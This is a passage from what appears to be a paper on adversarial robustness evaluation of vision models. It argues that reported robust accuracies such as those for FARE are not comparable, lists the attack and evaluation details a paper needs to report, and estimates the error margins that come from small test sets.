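| Nie and colleagues, 16 data sets | ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | AutoAttack, 50 steps | 50.1 | 48.3 |

The lowest figure comes from the simplest attack, so attack strength can't explain the whole range. The fine-tuning images, the test sets and the source of the gradients also differ. "FARE at 4/255" doesn't identify a result. For others to compare or repeat one, a paper has to give:

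- the exact weights, including the images and the budget used for fine-tuning
- the norm, the budget in pixel values from 0 to 1, and the image size at which the attacker adds the perturbation
- the loss, with its logit scale, its texts and the way it picks any target class
- the number of steps and restarts, the step size, the starting point, the numerical precision, and whether the attack returns its last image or its best one
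- the model that supplied the gradients, and whether they passed through every part of the defence
- the number of test images, and whether images that the model mislabels without an attack count as failures

Attacks are slow, so evaluators save time by testing few images, which widens the margin of error. Schlarmann and colleagues attack 1,000 images per data set, which gives a measured accuracy of 30% a margin of about three points either way. The results of Su and Balogh's adaptive attacks are all multiples of 1/240, which suggests they used 240 images per data set. With that many images, the 47.5% accuracy that ATAC kept on Caltech-256 under the second adaptive attack has a margin of about six points either way.
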